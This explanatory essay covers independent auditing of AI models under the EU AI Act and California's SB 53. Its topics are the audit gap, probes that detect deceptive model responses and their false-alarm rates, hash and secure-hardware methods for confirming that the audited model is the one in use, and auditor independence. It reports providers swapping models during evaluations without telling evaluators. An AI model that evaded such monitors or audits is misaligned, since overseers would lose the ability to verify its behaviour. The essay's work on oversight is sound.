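| EU AI Act, Article 86 | For people subject to certain decisions, a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not by itself: a list of attention heads would mean little to an applicant, and a claim about most decisions may be wrong about theirs |
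| California's SB 53 | Disclosures about catastrophic risk, and reports of critical safety incidents | It does not ask for one |

A lender does not have to file the EU documentation yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

When the duties do apply, a weak explanation may be enough to comply. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu discuss another part of the Act, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. The Act does not say how accurate their interpretation must be or how anyone should check it, so a provider could arguably comply with a picture of which words the model attended to.

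Mahale proposes a much stricter criterion, under which most analyses have to agree. Mahale used the circuits from GPT-2 small to derive statements for the person affected by a decision and for the system's overseers. Even when the statement for the affected person could take only two forms, 72.9% of analyses produced the more common one, short of the 80% that the loosest version of the criterion requires.

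SB 53 gives outsiders even less to check. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required a third party to assess the safety of the most capable models. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but replaced the outside assessment with disclosure. SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho, it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

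### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a law's evidence presupposes and the access that independent evaluators can routinely get. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they placed both kinds of access on a five-step scale that starts with observing a model's behaviour, and then rated the gap:

- green if evaluators already have the necessary access;
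- amber if they could get it through carefully controlled arrangements;
- red if evaluators do not yet use the necessary access at scale, even if a few have had it in one-off arrangements.

They rated SB 53 red and gave amber to Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. They rated Singapore's AI Verify scheme partly green because it includes many properties that people can test from outputs.

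The ratings depend heavily on interpretation. Seth and Sankarapu list a model's behaviour and its documentation as the evidence for both SB 53 and Article 55, yet rate one red and the other amber. The difference makes sense only if they are judging what it would take to verify claims about catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require anyone to verify such claims, so a developer can comply with the law while the gap remains. They report that their overall result holds under other plausible ratings. Their estimate of what evaluators can get dates from 2024 and 2025, before the agreements to embed evaluators.

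To narrow the gap, they propose a pilot that would build on the voluntary testing some developers already allow before release. It would add internal evidence from probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training. They also want laws to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry. They do not ask for a legal mandate because they accept that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap by itself.

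The case for probes is weaker than their proponents suggest. Proponents cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, more than 90% of the alarms would be false. Results from Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that probes would do even worse on unfamiliar kinds of deception. A pilot should therefore include some kinds that the probes' builders have never seen.

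Patching results depend on choices that competent analysts disagree about, so the pilot would have to fix those choices beforehand. Comparing two versions of a model cannot reveal a behaviour that the earlier version already had. The pilot would also be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline to take part. Even so, it could show whether the extra evidence ever changes an evaluator's conclusion.

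### Is the audited model the one in use?

An auditor's findings apply only to the model the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models during evaluations, and switched to weaker or compressed versions when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators.

The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, and constructing a second file with the same string is not feasible. If a developer publishes the hash of version 7, an auditor can confirm that it received the weights of version 7. But the hash does not show which weights the developer's server is running. It also does not measure how much two versions differ, because rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash as completely as retraining the model.

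Outsiders can look for changes in a model by regularly sending it the same prompts and comparing the distribution of answers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop such statistical signatures. These signatures may not detect small changes.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, offer a stronger guarantee based on a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. Their method has four steps:

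1. The protected area starts a published program, and the hardware signs a statement of which program is running. The developer and the auditor check the signature.
2. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test code and data. Neither can see what the other has sent.
3. The program runs the tests and issues a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, code and data. The record goes into a public log.
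4. When the model is in use, it runs in another protected area, which checks that its hash matches the log and signs each answer. A user can then confirm that the audited model produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues tested this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B and three ordinary benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens with protection cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for such models. Protection multiplied the cost by 2.2 on similar hardware. Compared with the graphics processor, the protected run cost nearly 50 times as much and was about 110 times slower. They expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times. However, the largest models need several graphics processors, and in 2025 protected areas could not span them.

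An auditor could test a mechanism claim without seeing the weights by submitting code that ablates heads and patches activations instead of running a benchmark. Schnabl and colleagues did not try this. Their program releases only one overall result, which protects the developer's secrets but would prevent the auditor from following up anything unexpected. And if only a compressed model fits in the protected area, someone would still have to show that the same mechanism operates in the full model.

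Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several companies' hardware would let people choose which company to trust, but then a flaw in any one company's hardware could leak the weights.

With a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders don't have to trust a hardware company. The developer runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the weights with the published hash gave this output for this input. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. Schnabl and colleagues say that one such system is orders of magnitude slower. At that speed, a lender might use it for a few disputed refusals, but not for every application.

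All these methods can show which computation took place, but they can't show whether the test was a good one. They also miss anything outside the protected computation, which in the lender's case could include the fraud filter. The published hashes should therefore cover the model's instructions and any filters as well as its weights.

### An audit from start to finish

An outside audit of a mechanism claim could combine these methods with experimental controls. Researchers and auditors have tried most of the following steps separately, but no published audit appears to have combined them.

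1. The developer registers the claim before the auditor begins. The registration gives the model's hash, the decision class, the named parts, the predicted results and the results that would refute the claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend such registration for audits, and some researchers already practise it. Mahale, for example, also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and kept a dated log of every departure from the registered plan.

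2. The auditor chooses the test inputs and keeps them secret. Some should come at random from real use. Others should separate the claim from its rivals, like the well-paid applicants in poor areas. Evaluators already use private tests to find out what models can do. The incomplete first set of transcripts from OpenAI is a good reason not to leave the choice to the developer.

3. A second team studies the same model and decision class without seeing the claim. It may well name different parts, which would not settle whether the mechanism is different. Each team should therefore predict the results of the other's interventions before anyone runs them. Human teams have worked without knowing the answer in auditing games, but on models with planted behaviours. Brundage and colleagues call for several independently chosen teams only at their highest level of assurance, which nobody can yet provide.

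4. Someone outside the review team replaces part of the evidence with evidence from unrelated decisions. For each of 20 decisions, a coin toss could determine whether the reviewers see the right evidence. Reviewers who could not tell the difference would identify 15 or more correctly only about 2% of the time. Yoo has tried mismatched evidence on an AI auditor, which mostly failed to notice, but not on human reviewers.

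5. The auditor publishes a verdict on the claim as registered, including the failed tests, the access the auditor had and whatever remains untested. The developer may correct factual errors but not change the conclusion. If it refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. METR's statement about redactions is a workable model for handling confidential details.

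6. The verdict lapses when its conditions no longer hold. A new hash, different instructions, a new application form or a serious incident should all trigger a repeat, as should a change in the pattern of decisions. Certificates in aviation and information security already depend on conditions of this kind. Most evaluations of AI models are still one-off.

A hurried auditor would be most likely to skip the second team and the mismatched evidence. These are also the steps that test the auditors themselves, so an audit without them gives little reason to think other auditors would have reached the same verdict.

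### Trade secrets, fees and independence

An auditor who has a model's weights can copy the model, so developers have good reason to be careful about sharing them. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small team examines confidential information in a secured room and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, using its machines.

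Publication is harder to agree on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. For a mechanism claim, the two sides could agree to publish the verdict and withhold the details. Reporting that 12 named heads failed a patching test would reveal very little to a competitor about how to build the model, so a developer would need a better reason than protecting trade secrets to suppress that result.

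More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and to refuse payment that depends on the findings. It also calls for developers to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

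That last condition does not remove the financial pressure, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before its accounting fraud was exposed. Brundage and colleagues would like alternatives to payment by the audited company, such as fees from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They have little evidence about which would work best.

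They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one at the next level would cost $1 million or more. Ongoing audits with white-box access could cost several million dollars a year. An audit of a single mechanism claim should be cheaper, since these figures also cover auditing a company's wider practices. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse the transcripts.

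The need for access can influence an auditor as much as money can. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with developers. It knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and says this affected judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. This disclosure helps, but readers can't know how the report would have read without that concern.

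The AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it, and the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement.

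Strict rules about who may audit would be hard to apply immediately because few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the main organisations evaluating the most capable models have only a few hundred full-time staff working on safety, and presumably only some of them can run a patching experiment. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees help with narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company. Neither rule addresses the pressure METR described, which would ease only if auditors were sure of access to the next model whatever they wrote about this one.
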